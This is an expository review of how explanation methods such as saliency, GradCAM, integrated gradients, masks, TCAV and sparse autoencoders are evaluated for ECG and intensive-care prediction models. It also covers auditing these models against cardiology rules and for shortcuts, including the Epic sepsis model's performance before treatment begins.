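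Agreement varied less by diagnosis than by method. The average ranged from 0.54 for low QRS voltage and left ventricular hypertrophy to 0.62 for first-degree atrioventricular block, which textbooks define by a single measurement, a long PR interval. These results undermine the common practice of reporting a new feature of a disease from one network's heatmaps. They don't show that the maps are unfaithful, since two good networks can rely on different leads.

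Arends and colleagues randomised the weights of only one network, a detector of atrial fibrillation, to save computing time. Every method's map soon lost much of its resemblance to the original map. For nine methods, the correlation between the two maps ended near zero. It fell more slowly for saliency, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation, and some correlation remained even when every layer was random.

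The final experiment disturbed the highest-scoring 30% of points. When the scores came from SmoothGrad, AUROC fell to about 0.50, which is no better than guessing. It fell to about 0.65 for saliency, Gradient × Input and DeepLiftSHAP, and to about 0.75 for most of the others. With GradCAM it was still 0.92, so the networks could diagnose almost as well without the points GradCAM rated most important.

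Saliency was also the only method to pass Wagner and colleagues' amplitude checks, which test whether the map concentrates on the wave and lead that the network measures. GradCAM was unlikely to pass the lead check because it can't separate the leads once a network's first layer has mixed them, which fixes its spatial specificity at 1/12. Integrated gradients tends to give tall waves high scores, so it can give the QRS complex a high score even when the network is estimating the height of a small P wave.

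### Why saliency does well on some tests and badly on another

Saliency and SmoothGrad seem to highlight the right places, yet part of their maps remains after all the network's learned weights are randomised. These results can all be true because the tests measure different properties. The amplitude checks measure whether a map finds a known location, the perturbation test measures whether changing the highlighted points hurts performance, and weight randomisation measures how much of the map comes from the learned weights.

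Suppose a saliency map is the sum of a learned part and a fixed part that follows steep slopes in any ECG. The QRS complex has the steepest slopes, so the fixed part highlights it whatever the network has learned. If the network does rely mainly on the QRS complex, the map will do well on location and perturbation tests partly because of the fixed part. One could measure this effect by using maps from the randomised network to choose which points to disturb in the trained one. If performance falls nearly as fast as with the trained network's maps, the learned part contributes little to the perturbation result.

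Some of the surviving correlation may arise because saliency scores are never negative. Two maps that are both larger around the QRS complex will correlate even if their networks have nothing in common. With signed scores, random positive and negative values tend to cancel, as Adebayo and colleagues found for integrated gradients. The lack of signs probably also inflates SmoothGrad's agreement between training runs, so its 0.82 should be compared with the correlation between maps from two unrelated networks, which is likely to be above zero.

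The perturbation result also deserves less weight because the replacement values contained random noise. Saliency and SmoothGrad give the highest scores to the points where small changes affect the output most. Adding noise at those points is bound to disrupt the network, whether or not they contained the information it needed for the diagnosis.

An earlier comparison by Suh, Kim and colleagues, *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods for Electrocardiogram* (2022), supports this suspicion. They tested 11 methods on a network that detects premature heartbeats in eight-second, single-lead recordings. Their perturbation test replaced each 64-millisecond window with its own average, which flattens the waves without adding noise. They replaced the most important windows first, then repeated the test starting with the least important, and scored each method by the gap between the two curves. A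 random ordering scored about 0, saliency scored 0.35, and integrated gradients and GradCAM both scored 0.89.

GradCAM also scored highest on their other two tests, which use beat-by-beat labels. Its highest point fell inside a premature beat 70% of the time, compared with 68% for integrated gradients, 36% for saliency and 19% for random scores. On overlap between the highlighted area and the premature beats, where 1 is perfect, GradCAM scored 0.48 and integrated gradients 0.22.

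The results probably differ from the Utrecht results because the tasks differ. In an eight-second recording, the network has to find an abnormal beat among several, so a blurry map that covers a whole beat is ideal. The recording also has only one lead, so it doesn't matter that GradCAM can't tell leads apart. The Utrecht networks received one beat in eight leads. Disturbing GradCAM's top 30% of points there disturbs 30% of the beat in every lead, whereas other methods can concentrate on the leads that matter.

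Suh and colleagues assume in their overlap tests that the network relies on the premature beat itself, although the unusually short gap before it is also a clue. Their published figures for saliency and guided backpropagation are identical to four decimal places on all three tests, which suggests that the software computed the same map for both methods. They acknowledge that they tested only premature beats.

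| Test | Saliency | GradCAM | What a good result shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating the height of a wave (Wagner and colleagues) | Passed | Failed | The map can find a known wave and lead |
| Disturbing 30% of points with noise (Arends and colleagues); AUROC, lower is better | About 0.65 | 0.92 | The network is sensitive to changes at the highlighted points |
| Flattening windows (Suh and colleagues); higher is better | 0.35 | 0.89 | The output depends on the waveform in the highlighted windows |
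| Highest point falls in a premature beat (Suh and colleagues); higher is better | 0.36 | 0.70 | The map finds the beat that carries the label |
| Randomising all weights (Arends and colleagues); lower correlation is better | Some correlation remains | Near zero | The map depends on what the network learned |

GradCAM is a reasonable choice for finding an abnormal beat in a long strip, but a poor one for finding a wave or lead within a beat. Saliency is more defensible for locating a wave, if the user first checks how much of the map stays the same when that network is randomised.

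### Do the results carry over to other networks?

In *From signal to bedside*, a published reply to Arends and colleagues, Bhardwaj, Vasudev and Jayaraman (2026) accept the findings but question how far they generalise. All the ECGs came from one hospital, and all 90 networks shared one convolutional architecture. Arends and colleagues had also adjusted the methods' settings until the maps stopped changing visibly. The instability might partly reflect these choices, and Bhardwaj and colleagues want tests on other architectures, including transformers (networks built on attention layers).

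In 2023, Turbé and colleagues compared six methods across network architectures that detect right bundle branch block, a delay in the signal to the right ventricle. They trained the networks on partly corrupted recordings, which accustomed the networks to noise. Each method's score was the area under a curve of how far the network's output fell as the test replaced the points the method ranked most important, so higher is better. On a transformer, Shapley sampling, which averages over a random selection of orderings, scored highest at 0.62, compared with 0.16 for random importance scores. On a convolutional network, DeepLiftSHAP scored highest at 0.47, compared with 0.34 for Shapley sampling and 0.05 for random importance scores. KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley scores by fitting a linear model to perturbed recordings, scored 0.03 on the convolutional network, which was worse than random.

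The ranking thus depends on the architecture, so the Utrecht ranking may not hold for a transformer. The two studies also differ on Shapley sampling, which was not among the four best methods in Utrecht. This may be because Arends and colleagues ranked points by absolute score, so they disturbed evidence for and against a diagnosis together and the effects may have cancelled, whereas Turbé and colleagues deleted only points with positive scores. Turbé and colleagues didn't test saliency or GradCAM, so their study can't show which of those is better.

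They also checked whether the size of each score matched its point's effect on the output. If the deleted points hold half of the total positive score, the output should fall by a corresponding amount. None of the methods showed this relationship. A point with a score of 0.10 usually mattered more than one with 0.05, but it didn't necessarily account for 10% of a prediction of 1. This weakens the main attraction of integrated gradients, which is that its scores add up to the change in output. The sum is correct, but the individual scores don't reliably show how the output would change if parts of the signal were missing.

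Even a ranking can be useful. The Shapley map for right bundle branch block highlighted a compact feature that cardiologists also use. It indicated that the network relied almost entirely on one lead, although other common criteria for the condition use different leads. A hospital would want to know that before using the network on recordings where that lead is noisy or misplaced.

In *Evaluating gradient-based explanation methods for neural network ECG analysis using heatmaps*, Storås, Mæland and colleagues (2024) tested nine explanation methods on a network that estimated intervals and amplitudes. Here too, the best method depended on the task, in this case which measurement the network was estimating. Medical experts also rated the heatmaps, and their ratings differed considerably from the results of a perturbation test. This would be expected if experts judge plausibility and the test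 measures something closer to faithfulness.

Storås and colleagues recommend applying several methods to find the most suitable one. That seems sensible if a test on the task at hand decides between them, but it is risky if the user looks at all the maps first, because one of a dozen conflicting maps has a good chance of matching the textbook. Arends and colleagues warn about similar cherry-picking of examples.

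A random ordering of points is a useful minimum for such a test, since disturbing any part of a signal does some damage. In *Integration of Machine Learning Techniques in ECG-Based Multiclass Arrhythmia Classification*, deleting the top 20% of points reduced the network's confidence by 42.6%, compared with 12.4% for a random attribution baseline. The Utrecht study compared the methods only with each other, so it is hard to tell whether GradCAM's 0.92 is better than chance.

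Bhardwaj and colleagues also object that none of these experiments measures how a map affects a doctor's decision. They propose randomised studies in which some readers see only the AI's prediction and others also see an explanation. The studies would measure diagnostic accuracy, whether the readers' confidence matches their accuracy, and how often they overrule the AI when it is wrong.

### A new explanation every five minutes

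The ECG networks in these studies produce one output per recording, while an intensive-care model updates its prediction throughout a patient's stay, and each update can have its own explanation. *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications* (Yadav and Subbian, 2025) applied 14 methods to a network that estimates, every five minutes, whether a patient's circulation will fail within the next 12 hours. The paper defines failure as blood lactate above 2 mmol/L plus either a mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg or treatment with a vasoactive drug, which acts on the blood vessels or heart. The network is a small transformer with 28,600 parameters and an AUROC of 0.97.

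The record has F = 231 variables and T = 2,016 time steps, which is seven days. One map therefore has 231 × 2,016 = 465,696 scores. But the network makes 2,016 predictions, each with its own map, and many methods produce a separate map for each of the C = 2 classes (failure and no failure). The full output is

T × T × F × C = 2,016 × 2,016 × 231 × 2 ≈ 1.88 billion scores

for a single patient. The first T counts the predictions and the second counts the times of the measurements that might explain them.

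Much of this is redundant. The network is causal, meaning each prediction can use only present and past measurements, so almost half the scores should be zero. The two class probabilities also add up to 1, so in gradient methods the scores for one class are the negatives of those for the other. That still leaves about 470 million numbers, which Yadav and Subbian see no clear way to combine. One could average the maps or merge them over a rolling window, but a short-lived warning sign could disappear in the average.

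Methods that rerun the network after each deletion would need 465,696 reruns to delete the values one at a time, and the resulting maps looked like random noise. Deleting longer stretches takes fewer reruns, but the analyst has to choose their length without knowing how long a warning sign lasts.

### Why neighbouring maps differ

Yadav and Subbian tested how stable the maps were by picking two patients and comparing each patient's maps for two consecutive time steps. The maps differed substantially, although a patient's condition rarely changes much in five minutes. Yadav and Subbian regard this instability as a failure of the methods.

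The layout of the maps may explain part of the difference. Gradient and Shapley-type methods gave the highest scores to the current time step and almost none to earlier steps. The map for step 199 would then highlight column 199 and the map for step 200 would highlight column 200, so the two would share almost no highlighted cells, even if both reflected low blood pressure at the current step. Arranging the scores by how long before the prediction each measurement was taken would remove this effect.

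The network's behaviour may also change between two steps, for instance because a new lactate result has arrived or a nurse has started a drug. A faithful map should then change too. To tell whether a change in the map comes from the network or from an unstable method, an analyst would have to compare it with the change in the output.

Another complication is that both patients were already in circulatory failure at the time steps examined, while the task is to predict failure in patients who are not yet in it. The network still outputs a number at those steps, but training may not have made that number meaningful.

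Yadav and Subbian also criticize the explanations for giving almost no importance to earlier values, since this hides the early signs that a doctor or developer would like to see. But the explanations could equally be correct. Failure is defined by current lactate, blood pressure and treatment, so a network might predict it well using mostly the latest values. Deleting the previous six hours and rerunning the network would show whether it used them.

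### How the future leaks into an explanation

Because the network is causal, a measurement at time s cannot affect the prediction at an earlier time t:

∂f_t / ∂x_s = 0 for every s > t

In an explanation of the prediction at time t, any non-zero score after t is therefore an error. But Yadav and Subbian found that later measurements influenced the maps from methods that delete or swap values. They do not trace the cause, but this can happen in at least two ways.

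Later readings can affect the explanation of an earlier alarm in two ways. The first is through the replacement values. Suppose the analyst deletes Monday's blood pressure by replacing it with the patient's average for the week. If the pressure collapsed on Thursday, the average is low, and Monday's score depends on something that had not happened yet. The second is through the output being scored. Deleting Thursday's blood pressure changes Thursday's predictions, so if the software adds up the changes in all predictions instead of counting only the change in Monday's, Thursday's reading gets a score in an explanation of Monday's alarm.

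Such a map could mislead a developer into thinking the model had detected a warning sign before it existed. The analyst can easily check for this by changing the data after time t and recomputing the explanation, which should be identical.

### Learned masks and smoothness

Yadav and Subbian also tried methods designed for time series, with mixed results. Temporal integrated gradients attributed most of the prediction to one or two variables, whose scores stayed almost constant over time, so it did not indicate what had triggered the failure. FIT, which measures how much the predicted probabilities shift when particular observations become available, produced scores that jumped abruptly. RETAIN gave high scores mainly after the failure had begun, but it is a network architecture with built-in attention weights, which are weak evidence about how a different network works.

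They preferred two methods that learn a mask, a table with a number between 0 and 1 for every variable and time step. A 1 keeps the original value, and a 0 replaces it with an uninformative one. An optimisation procedure adjusts the mask to keep as few values as possible while the network's predictions stay nearly the same, and the values it keeps are the explanation.

DynaMask, the method from *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, also rewards smoothness. In simplified form it minimises

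change in predictions + λ₁ × Σ m(t, i) + λ₂ × Σ |m(t + 1, i) − m(t, i)|

where m(t, i) is the mask value for variable i at time t. The first sum penalises large masks and the second penalises jumps from one time step to the next. DynaMask replaces masked values with a local blur or moving average. ExtremalMask learns the replacement values along with the mask, which lets it take account of longer stretches of the record.

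The smoothness term can make the explanation include readings that the network doesn't use. Suppose a network relies on exactly two blood pressure readings, one at 2:00 and one at 3:00. The accurate mask has two spikes, and each goes up by 1 and down by 1, so the jumps add up to 4. A mask that stays at 1 for the whole hour has jumps that add up to only 2, but it also includes the 11 readings in between. Including them doesn't change the predictions, so the first term is the same for both masks. Compared with the accurate mask, the hour-long block lowers the penalty for jumps by 2λ₂ and raises the penalty for size by 11λ₁. The method therefore selects the block over the accurate mask if λ₂ is more than 5.5 times λ₁.

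For the two patients, both mask methods produced scores that changed gradually and rose as the failure approached. Yadav and Subbian take this as a sign that masks can capture early trends. But they judged the maps by eye, and both patients were unusual in having complete seven-day records with more than one period of failure. DynaMask's objective also partly guarantees smooth scores, so they aren't independent evidence that the network itself behaves smoothly.

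Unlike the other maps, the masks also give one T × F table for the whole stay. This avoids the billions of scores but no longer explains any particular alarm, since a reading from Monday can score highly because it supports a prediction on Tuesday. A single table may suit a developer reviewing a completed stay, the use Yadav and Subbian have in mind, but it is less suitable for a nurse who wants to know why an alarm has just sounded.

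A smooth map is not necessarily faithful to the network, and the deletion results of Jang and colleagues give some reason to doubt ExtremalMask's maps. On their network that predicts death in hospital, ExtremalMask (which they call Extrmask) scored well below integrated gradients. That network makes one prediction per patient, so the ranking could differ for one that updates every five minutes. Running the same test on the circulatory failure network, over many patients and at times before the failure begins, would show whether the network uses the early warning signs that the masks highlight.

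## Auditing a model against known medical rules

Even a faithful heatmap of one recording can't show an auditor how the model will behave on the next thousand patients. Wagner and colleagues also point out that published heatmaps are usually hand-picked.

Cardiology suits a more systematic check because software can measure the quantities in many of its diagnostic rules. An auditor can write down in advance what a good model should use, then look for it across a whole group of patients. Wagner and colleagues do this by averaging attribution maps over many patients and by testing whether a network responds to a named medical concept.

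### From single maps to a map of a patient group

An analyst can't average the maps of different patients point by point, because the 80th voltage reading may fall on a T wave in one recording and between two beats in another. Wagner and colleagues therefore first trained a separate network to find the parts of each heartbeat. For every moment in every lead, it outputs the probability of each of 24 segments, from the start of the P wave to the pause after the T wave. It processes all 12 leads together, so a clear wave in one lead can help it find a faint one in another.

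This network was trained on the output of an existing program, ECGDeli, and agrees with it at 75% of time points. The network is good at finding R peaks but poor at finding the exact start of the P wave, where only 15% of the points it marks match ECGDeli's. Some of the disagreement comes from errors in ECGDeli's output, since ECGDeli misses whole beats when the heart rate is high.

The second step is to align the beats. The analyst cuts the same window around each R peak from the ECG and the attribution map, then averages each set across beats. The result shows a typical heartbeat overlaid with its typical attribution scores.

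The third step turns the map into numbers for each lead and segment. If aᵢ(t) is the attribution in lead i at time t, and pᵢ(t, g) is the probability that this moment belongs to segment g, the score of the segment is

score(i, g) = Σₜ aᵢ(t) × pᵢ(t, g) / Σₜ pᵢ(t, g)

Suppose three neighbouring points have attributions of 2, 4 and 1, and their probabilities of belonging to the R peak are 0.5, 1 and 0.5. The R peak's score is (1 + 4 + 0.5) / 2 = 2.75. Dividing by the total probability makes this an average, so the long pause between beats doesn't get a high score just for being long.

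Finally, the analyst averages the scores across the 100 recordings to which the network gives the highest probability of a diagnosis. Wagner and colleagues did this for a small network (LeNet) and a much deeper one (XResNet), using saliency, the only method that passed their amplitude checks.

### Where the maps agree with the textbook

| Diagnosis | Textbook sign | Where the maps of both networks concentrate | Mismatch |
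|---|---|---|---|
| Left ventricular hypertrophy | Tall R wave in V5 plus deep S wave in V1 | R peaks in V5, V1 and V6; ST segment in V1 | Little weight on the S wave in V1 |
| Complete left bundle branch block | QRS complex of at least 120 ms, mostly pointing down in V1 | R peak in V1; also the late P wave, the stretch before the QRS complex and the early ST segment | The map can't show width |
| Old heart attack in the lower wall of the heart | Long, deep Q waves in II, III and aVF | Q waves in aVL, II, aVF and III | The rule does not include aVL |
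| Old heart attack in the front wall | No R peak in V1 to V3 | V1 and V2, from the start of the QRS complex to the R peak | Little weight on V3 |

Wagner and colleagues consider this good agreement and were surprised by how similarly the two networks ranked the segments. I think the change of leads between diagnoses is the best evidence in the table. A map that only followed steep slopes would highlight the QRS complex for every diagnosis, but it would not readily move from V1 to the limb leads when the diagnosis changes from a front-wall to a lower-wall heart attack.

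The mismatches are harder to interpret. The weight on aVL may be harmless, because aVL can be calculated from leads II and III. The lack of weight on the S wave in hypertrophy could mean that the networks learned a different rule, in which a tall R wave is enough, or that they use the S wave in a way that saliency does not detect. To find out, an auditor could make the S wave in V1 shallower in a set of test recordings, change nothing else and see whether the predicted probability of hypertrophy falls.

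### Evidence for and against a diagnosis

Saliency has no sign, so these maps can't show which waves count against a disease. In *Analysis of a Deep Learning Model for 12-Lead ECG Classification*, Bender, Beinecke and colleagues (2022) used integrated gradients, which does have a sign, and averaged the maps of healthy people as well as patients. They worked as outside auditors, testing a network that another team had built and trained on more than two million ECGs from Brazil. Their test data came from Chinese hospitals and included 200 recordings each of atrial fibrillation, left bundle branch block and normal hearts. They got similar results when they repeated the analysis on the German PTB-XL collection.

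In atrial fibrillation the P wave disappears. P waves in the healthy recordings had strongly negative scores, so the network was treating a visible P wave as evidence against the disease. The pattern was similar for left bundle branch block, in which the T wave normally points the opposite way from the QRS complex. These reversed T waves got only small positive scores in patients, while T waves pointing the usual way in healthy people got strongly negative scores. An auditor who looked only at the patients' maps might have concluded that the network barely used the T wave's direction.

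Another textbook sign of left bundle branch block is a broad R wave with no Q wave in leads on the left side of the chest, but the scores for V4 to V6 were centred near zero. Bender and colleagues suggest that the network may not have learned this sign.

The P-wave result is more convincing than the large scores on R peaks in atrial fibrillation, because integrated gradients tends to give tall waves higher scores and P waves are small. Bender and colleagues suspect that the R peaks matter because of their irregular spacing, since the QRS complex looks much the same in atrial fibrillation as in healthy people. However, they acknowledge that their maps can't distinguish the effect of the peaks' spacing from that of their shape.

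When an individual recording contained noise or a drifting baseline, the scores often clustered there, a problem that the averages had hidden. In one patient with atrial fibrillation, they clustered around an artefact in V1, and the network gave the disease a probability of only 0.008. In another, they also clustered around an artefact, but the network still made the right diagnosis with a probability of about 0.90, so a check of accuracy alone would count this case as a success.

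### Testing for a named concept

Because a map can't separate a wave's width from its height or shape, Wagner and colleagues also used TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors). It works as follows for the concept "QRS complex of at least 120 milliseconds" and the diagnosis of left bundle branch block.

1. The analyst collects recordings with a wide QRS complex and a random set without one. Wagner and colleagues took the widths from a commercial ECG program.
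2. The analyst runs both sets through the trained network, saves the activations f(x) of one hidden layer and fits a linear classifier that separates the two sets. The direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary is the concept vector, v. Moving the activations along v makes a recording look more like the wide-QRS examples.
3. For each patient x with left bundle branch block, the analyst calculates how the network's output for that diagnosis changes along v. If h is the part of the network after the hidden layer, this is S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v.
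4. The TCAV score is the share of these patients for whom S(x) is positive.

For example, suppose the layer has only two activations, the concept vector is (0.8, 0.6), and the gradient for one patient is (2, −1). Then S = 2 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.6 = 1.0, so a step towards a wider QRS complex raises the output. If S is positive for 93 of 100 patients, the TCAV score is 0.93. A score near 0 means the concept consistently lowers the output, and a score near 0.5 means it has no consistent effect.

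A linear classifier always produces some direction, even for a concept that the layer doesn't represent. Wagner and colleagues therefore consider a layer only if the classifier separates the two sets with more than 70% accuracy. They also train ten networks of each type and fit ten concept vectors in each, using new random recordings every time. This gives 100 scores for each combination of layer, concept and diagnosis. They count a concept as consistently used only if the middle half of these scores spans less than 0.25 and does not include 0.5.

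All three medical concepts passed the test for their own diagnoses, in both types of network and nearly every layer tested. A wide QRS complex raised the output for left bundle branch block, a high Sokolow-Lyon index raised it for hypertrophy, and abnormal Q waves raised it for old heart attacks. A wide QRS complex and abnormal Q waves also lowered the output for "normal", but a high Sokolow-Lyon index did not do so consistently, which makes sense because many healthy people exceed its threshold.

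Wagner and colleagues then tested two concepts, being over 75 and being female, that are not signs of any one disease. The networks received only voltages, so they could use age or sex only by inferring it from the ECG. In one layer of the small network, the age concept lowered the output for "normal" and raised it for hypertrophy and both kinds of heart attack. In two layers of the deep network, it raised the output for every disease examined. The female concept raised the output for "normal" in both networks. In the small network, it also lowered the output for lower-wall heart attacks and, to some extent, for hypertrophy.

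These differences partly reflect who is in PTB-XL, where women are more often labelled normal than men. Relying on this pattern may raise average accuracy on PTB-XL, but it could delay the diagnosis of a woman with a heart attack, and the proportions may differ at another hospital. Wagner and colleagues leave open whether a model should be allowed to use such attributes, but their test lets a certifying body discover that it does, which the body could not learn from a highlighted wave.

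### What the concept vector stands for

The positive results for the three diagnoses are weaker evidence than they appear. For each diagnosis, Wagner and colleagues chose the textbook rule that best matched the labels. Patients with complete left bundle branch block have a wide QRS complex by definition, so many of the wide-QRS examples come from these patients. These examples also differ from a random set in the shape of lead V1 and the direction of the T wave. The linear classifier can use any of these differences, so the vector labelled "QRS width" may partly represent other features of left bundle branch block. Moving along such a vector would raise the output for that diagnosis in almost any competent network, including one that does not use QRS width.

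An auditor could reduce this problem by choosing examples whose QRS complex is wide for another reason, such as a pacemaker or right bundle branch block, or by stretching the QRS complex in existing recordings. The TCAV score also counts only whether a concept raises the model's output, not by how much, so a concept that slightly raises the output for every patient scores 1.0, the same as one that determines the diagnosis.

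Pooling the runs can also hide one network's low scores, which is a problem if the audit concerns a particular product. Suppose nine networks always score 0.95 for a concept and the tenth always scores 0.20. The middle half of the 100 scores are then all 0.95, so the concept passes. The pooled scores show whether this type of network usually learns the rule, but a hospital about to install the tenth network needs that network's own scores.

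### Features that nobody named in advance

Some newer methods, unlike TCAV, start from the network's internal activations, sort them into recurring patterns and only then compare those patterns with medical knowledge.

In *Explaining deep learning for ECG using time-localized clusters*, Boubekki, Patlatzoglou and colleagues (2025) stretch the activations of a convolutional network's last three blocks to the same length and use them to sort each moment of the recording into one of 20 clusters. The procedure used no wave boundaries, but it produced clusters that matched parts of the heartbeat. In normal recordings, three of these clusters covered the start, peak and end of the T wave.

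A simple classifier trained only on the share of each recording that fell into each cluster reproduced 93% of the network's yes-or-no outputs, but it found only 75% of the diagnoses the network made. The clusters therefore retain much, but not all, of what the network uses. The network itself was fairly weak, with an average AUROC of 0.79.

Clusters don't require averaging over beats, so they can reveal an abnormality that occurs only occasionally. One ten-second recording, labelled "conduction disturbance", contained three extra beats that started in the ventricles. The clusters marked all three, yet the network classified the recording as normal. Boubekki and colleagues argue that this isn't necessarily a mistake, since most of the recording was normal. But the example shows that a network can represent a medically important event without that event determining its output, so an auditor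 who finds the right pattern inside a network still has to check whether the prediction depends on it.

Duan, Al-Kindi and Naik (2026), in *CADENCE*, look for much finer patterns in a foundation model, a large network that researchers train once on many recordings and then adapt to different tasks. A single entry in its hidden activations usually responds to several unrelated things. They therefore train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each set of 768 activations as a sum of a few features from a dictionary of 8,192:

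x ≈ W z + b

Here x is the list of activations, W contains the dictionary, b is a constant, and z measures how strongly each feature is present. On average, only 128 entries of z are non-zero.

Some of the features are easy to recognise. One activates on a single premature beat but not on the normal beats around it. Another activates on the flat stretch between beats and identifies a slow heart rhythm with an AUROC of 0.98. Averaging the beats into a single heartbeat would lose both patterns. For the same reason, Duan and colleagues describe each recording by a feature's highest activation instead of its average.

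They also tested whether the features affect a prediction. They trained a linear predictor of left bundle branch block on the foundation model's last layer, found the feature that contributed most to its output, and set that feature to zero in 80 confident cases. The log-odds of the diagnosis (the logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the predicted probability) fell by 0.62. Removing a random feature or one for atrial fibrillation had no effect.

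For a patient with a predicted probability of 0.90, a fall of 0.62 in the log-odds leaves a probability of 0.83, so most of the diagnosis rests on other features. I doubt the experiment tells us much beyond the attribution that selected the feature. The predictor is linear and the dictionary adds its features together, so removing the largest positive contributor must lower the output. Duan and colleagues picked the atrial fibrillation feature partly because the predictor did not respond to it. Removing a feature from an early layer and letting the rest of the network run would be a harder test.

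*ECG-InterpBench* (Duan, 2026) reports less promising results. It compared six ECG foundation models on 49 measurements, such as heart rate and QRS duration. For each measurement, the benchmark selects the best single feature on training data and calculates its correlation with the measurement in new patients. The average correlation was 0.27 to 0.35, depending on the model. At one dictionary size, features with random directions scored only 0.03 to 0.09 lower. Heart rate and QRS duration were among the easiest measurements to find, which is encouraging for audits of the rules that use them.

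The features also changed when Duan retrained the autoencoder from a different random start. Identical features have a cosine similarity of 1, but the best matches between two runs exceeded chance by less than 0.38 on average, even for the most reproducible model. A hospital might therefore find a "wide QRS" feature in one run and no close match in the next, although the ECG model had not changed. So failing to find a suspicious feature is weak evidence that the model doesn't use it.

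Similar work on brain recordings is more tentative. *From Perturbation Sensitivity to Sparse Autoencoder Feature Interpretation* (2026) alters existing recordings to study sparse features in an EEG foundation model, and makes no clinical or diagnostic claims.

### From a valid feature to a safe model

A network can use a valid feature and an invalid one at the same time. Even if an audit convincingly shows that a network uses QRS width to detect left bundle branch block, that does not establish that the network works like a cardiologist or is safe.

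A network might compute the log-odds of the disease as −3 + 5w + 4h, where w is 1 if the QRS complex is wide and h is 1 if the recording contains the electrical hum of a particular machine. When there is no hum, its probabilities look sensible, at 0.88 for a patient with a wide QRS complex and 0.05 for a healthy patient. But a healthy patient recorded on the humming machine gets 0.73. A clean concept test for QRS width would still give this network a perfect score of 1.0, because increasing w always raises the output. A network without the hum term would get the same score.

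A group map could reveal the hum if most recordings contained it, but not if only a few did. Suppose 5 of the 100 recordings come from the faulty machine, and the hum gives lead V6 a score of 0.8 in each. If V6 scores zero in the other 95, its average is 0.04. Lead V1, with a score of 0.5 in every recording, would dominate the map, and the auditor would see the pattern described in textbooks.

Choosing the most confident predictions makes this blind spot larger. These are often the clearest cases, but the artefacts Bender and colleagues found were most visible in patients whose disease the network had missed. An auditor should also make separate maps for missed cases, false alarms and uncertain predictions, and for each machine, hospital, sex and age group. Maps for smaller groups will be noisier, so some apparent differences will be due to chance.

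Averaged maps also lose the spacing between beats, so rhythm features need their own tests. Wagner and colleagues point out that a concept test can check these features if the analyst defines a suitable concept, such as "irregular spacing". Such a test is essential for atrial fibrillation, because irregular spacing is one of its two main signs.

An audit against a medical rule also depends on the quality of the rule. Cardiologists used many of these rules when they labelled the training data, so a network that reproduces their labels will tend to agree with the rules even where they are wrong. For example, some tracings from women in PTB-XL were labelled as heart attacks but would now count as normal. A network that has learned the old criterion would pass an audit against it and still misdiagnose healthy women.

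Conversely, a network that departs from the textbook may still be sound. If it detects hypertrophy without using the S wave in V1, its rule may be better or worse than the textbook's, and only its performance on patients with an independent diagnosis, such as an ultrasound measurement of the heart muscle, can show which. The most useful result of an audit against known rules may be a clear failure. If a network for left bundle branch block doesn't respond when an auditor widens the QRS complex, the hospital has good reason to find out what the network relies on before using it on patients.

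## Auditing a model for unsuspected shortcuts

An auditor can use the textbook to list the features a network should use, but nobody can list every feature it should ignore. To find an unsuspected shortcut, the auditor has to start from how hospitals produce the recordings or from how the network behaves across many patients.

### How shortcuts get into a recording

Any feature of a recording can become a shortcut if a network can detect it and it occurs more often with one diagnosis than with others. Suppose a hospital records 1,000 emergency patients on one ECG machine and 1,000 clinic patients on another, and 300 of the emergency patients and 30 of the clinic patients are having a heart attack. A network that could recognise only which machine made the recording would detect heart attacks with an AUROC of 0.74.

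ECG machines differ in how well they suppress interference from the electricity supply and in which frequencies they filter out, and hospitals can change these settings. A filter that removes high frequencies rounds off the QRS complex. One that removes too many low frequencies can distort the ST segment, which doctors use to recognise heart attacks. The machine's effect is in the same part of the signal as the evidence of disease, so an auditor can't simply cut it out.

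In a well-known example of a shortcut, networks trained to detect pneumonia in X-rays also learned to recognise which hospital system took the image, because pneumonia was more common in some hospitals than in others (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, 2025).

Some shortcuts are medically meaningful. A pacemaker leaves a narrow spike on the ECG just before the beat it triggers, which shows that doctors have already treated the patient for a heart problem. A network meant to detect a weak ventricle could learn to associate the spike with heart disease in general. It would then do well on patients whose disease is already known and worse on those without a device, for whom a warning would be most useful. A similar pattern occurs in chest X-rays, where pacemakers are more common among patients with an enlarged heart.

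Hospital records reflect how staff care for patients. Staff usually take blood in the early morning so the results are ready for the doctors' rounds, and a test at another time often means somebody was worried about the patient. According to the review *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, the time of day a doctor orders a test predicts mortality, in some cases better than the result does.

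The amount of data is also informative. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf et al., 2014) examined the records of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic care. Patients classed as having severe, life-threatening disease had laboratory results on about five times as many days as healthy patients. A network can therefore learn a lot about how ill a patient is from which cells of the table are empty. That may be acceptable in a model that forecasts how many beds a hospital will need, but an alarm that relies on this pattern would mostly repeat what doctors already suspected when they ordered the tests.

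### A sepsis score before and after doctors act

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this matters for the Epic sepsis model, which many American hospitals use. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. The model, made by the medical-records software company Epic, is a logistic regression whose inputs include antibiotics. It produces a score from 0 to 100 every 20 minutes, and the University of Michigan's hospital, where the study took place, sends an alert at a score of 6.

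The study covered 77,582 hospital stays, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. Kamran and colleagues took the highest score in each stay up to a cut-off time, then moved the cut-off earlier. The earliest cut-off was when staff first ordered antibiotics, fluids, a lactate test or a blood culture, which suggested that they suspected sepsis.

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged stays with sepsis |
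|---|---|---|---|
| Until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Until the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Until the first order suggesting suspicion | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The score was thus no better than guessing before the staff had acted. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, they had placed such an order before the patient met the formal criteria. A survey of 153 clinicians, *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, found a similar gap using another common definition of sepsis. After reading descriptions of real cases, the clinicians recommended starting antibiotics an average of seven hours before the official time of onset.

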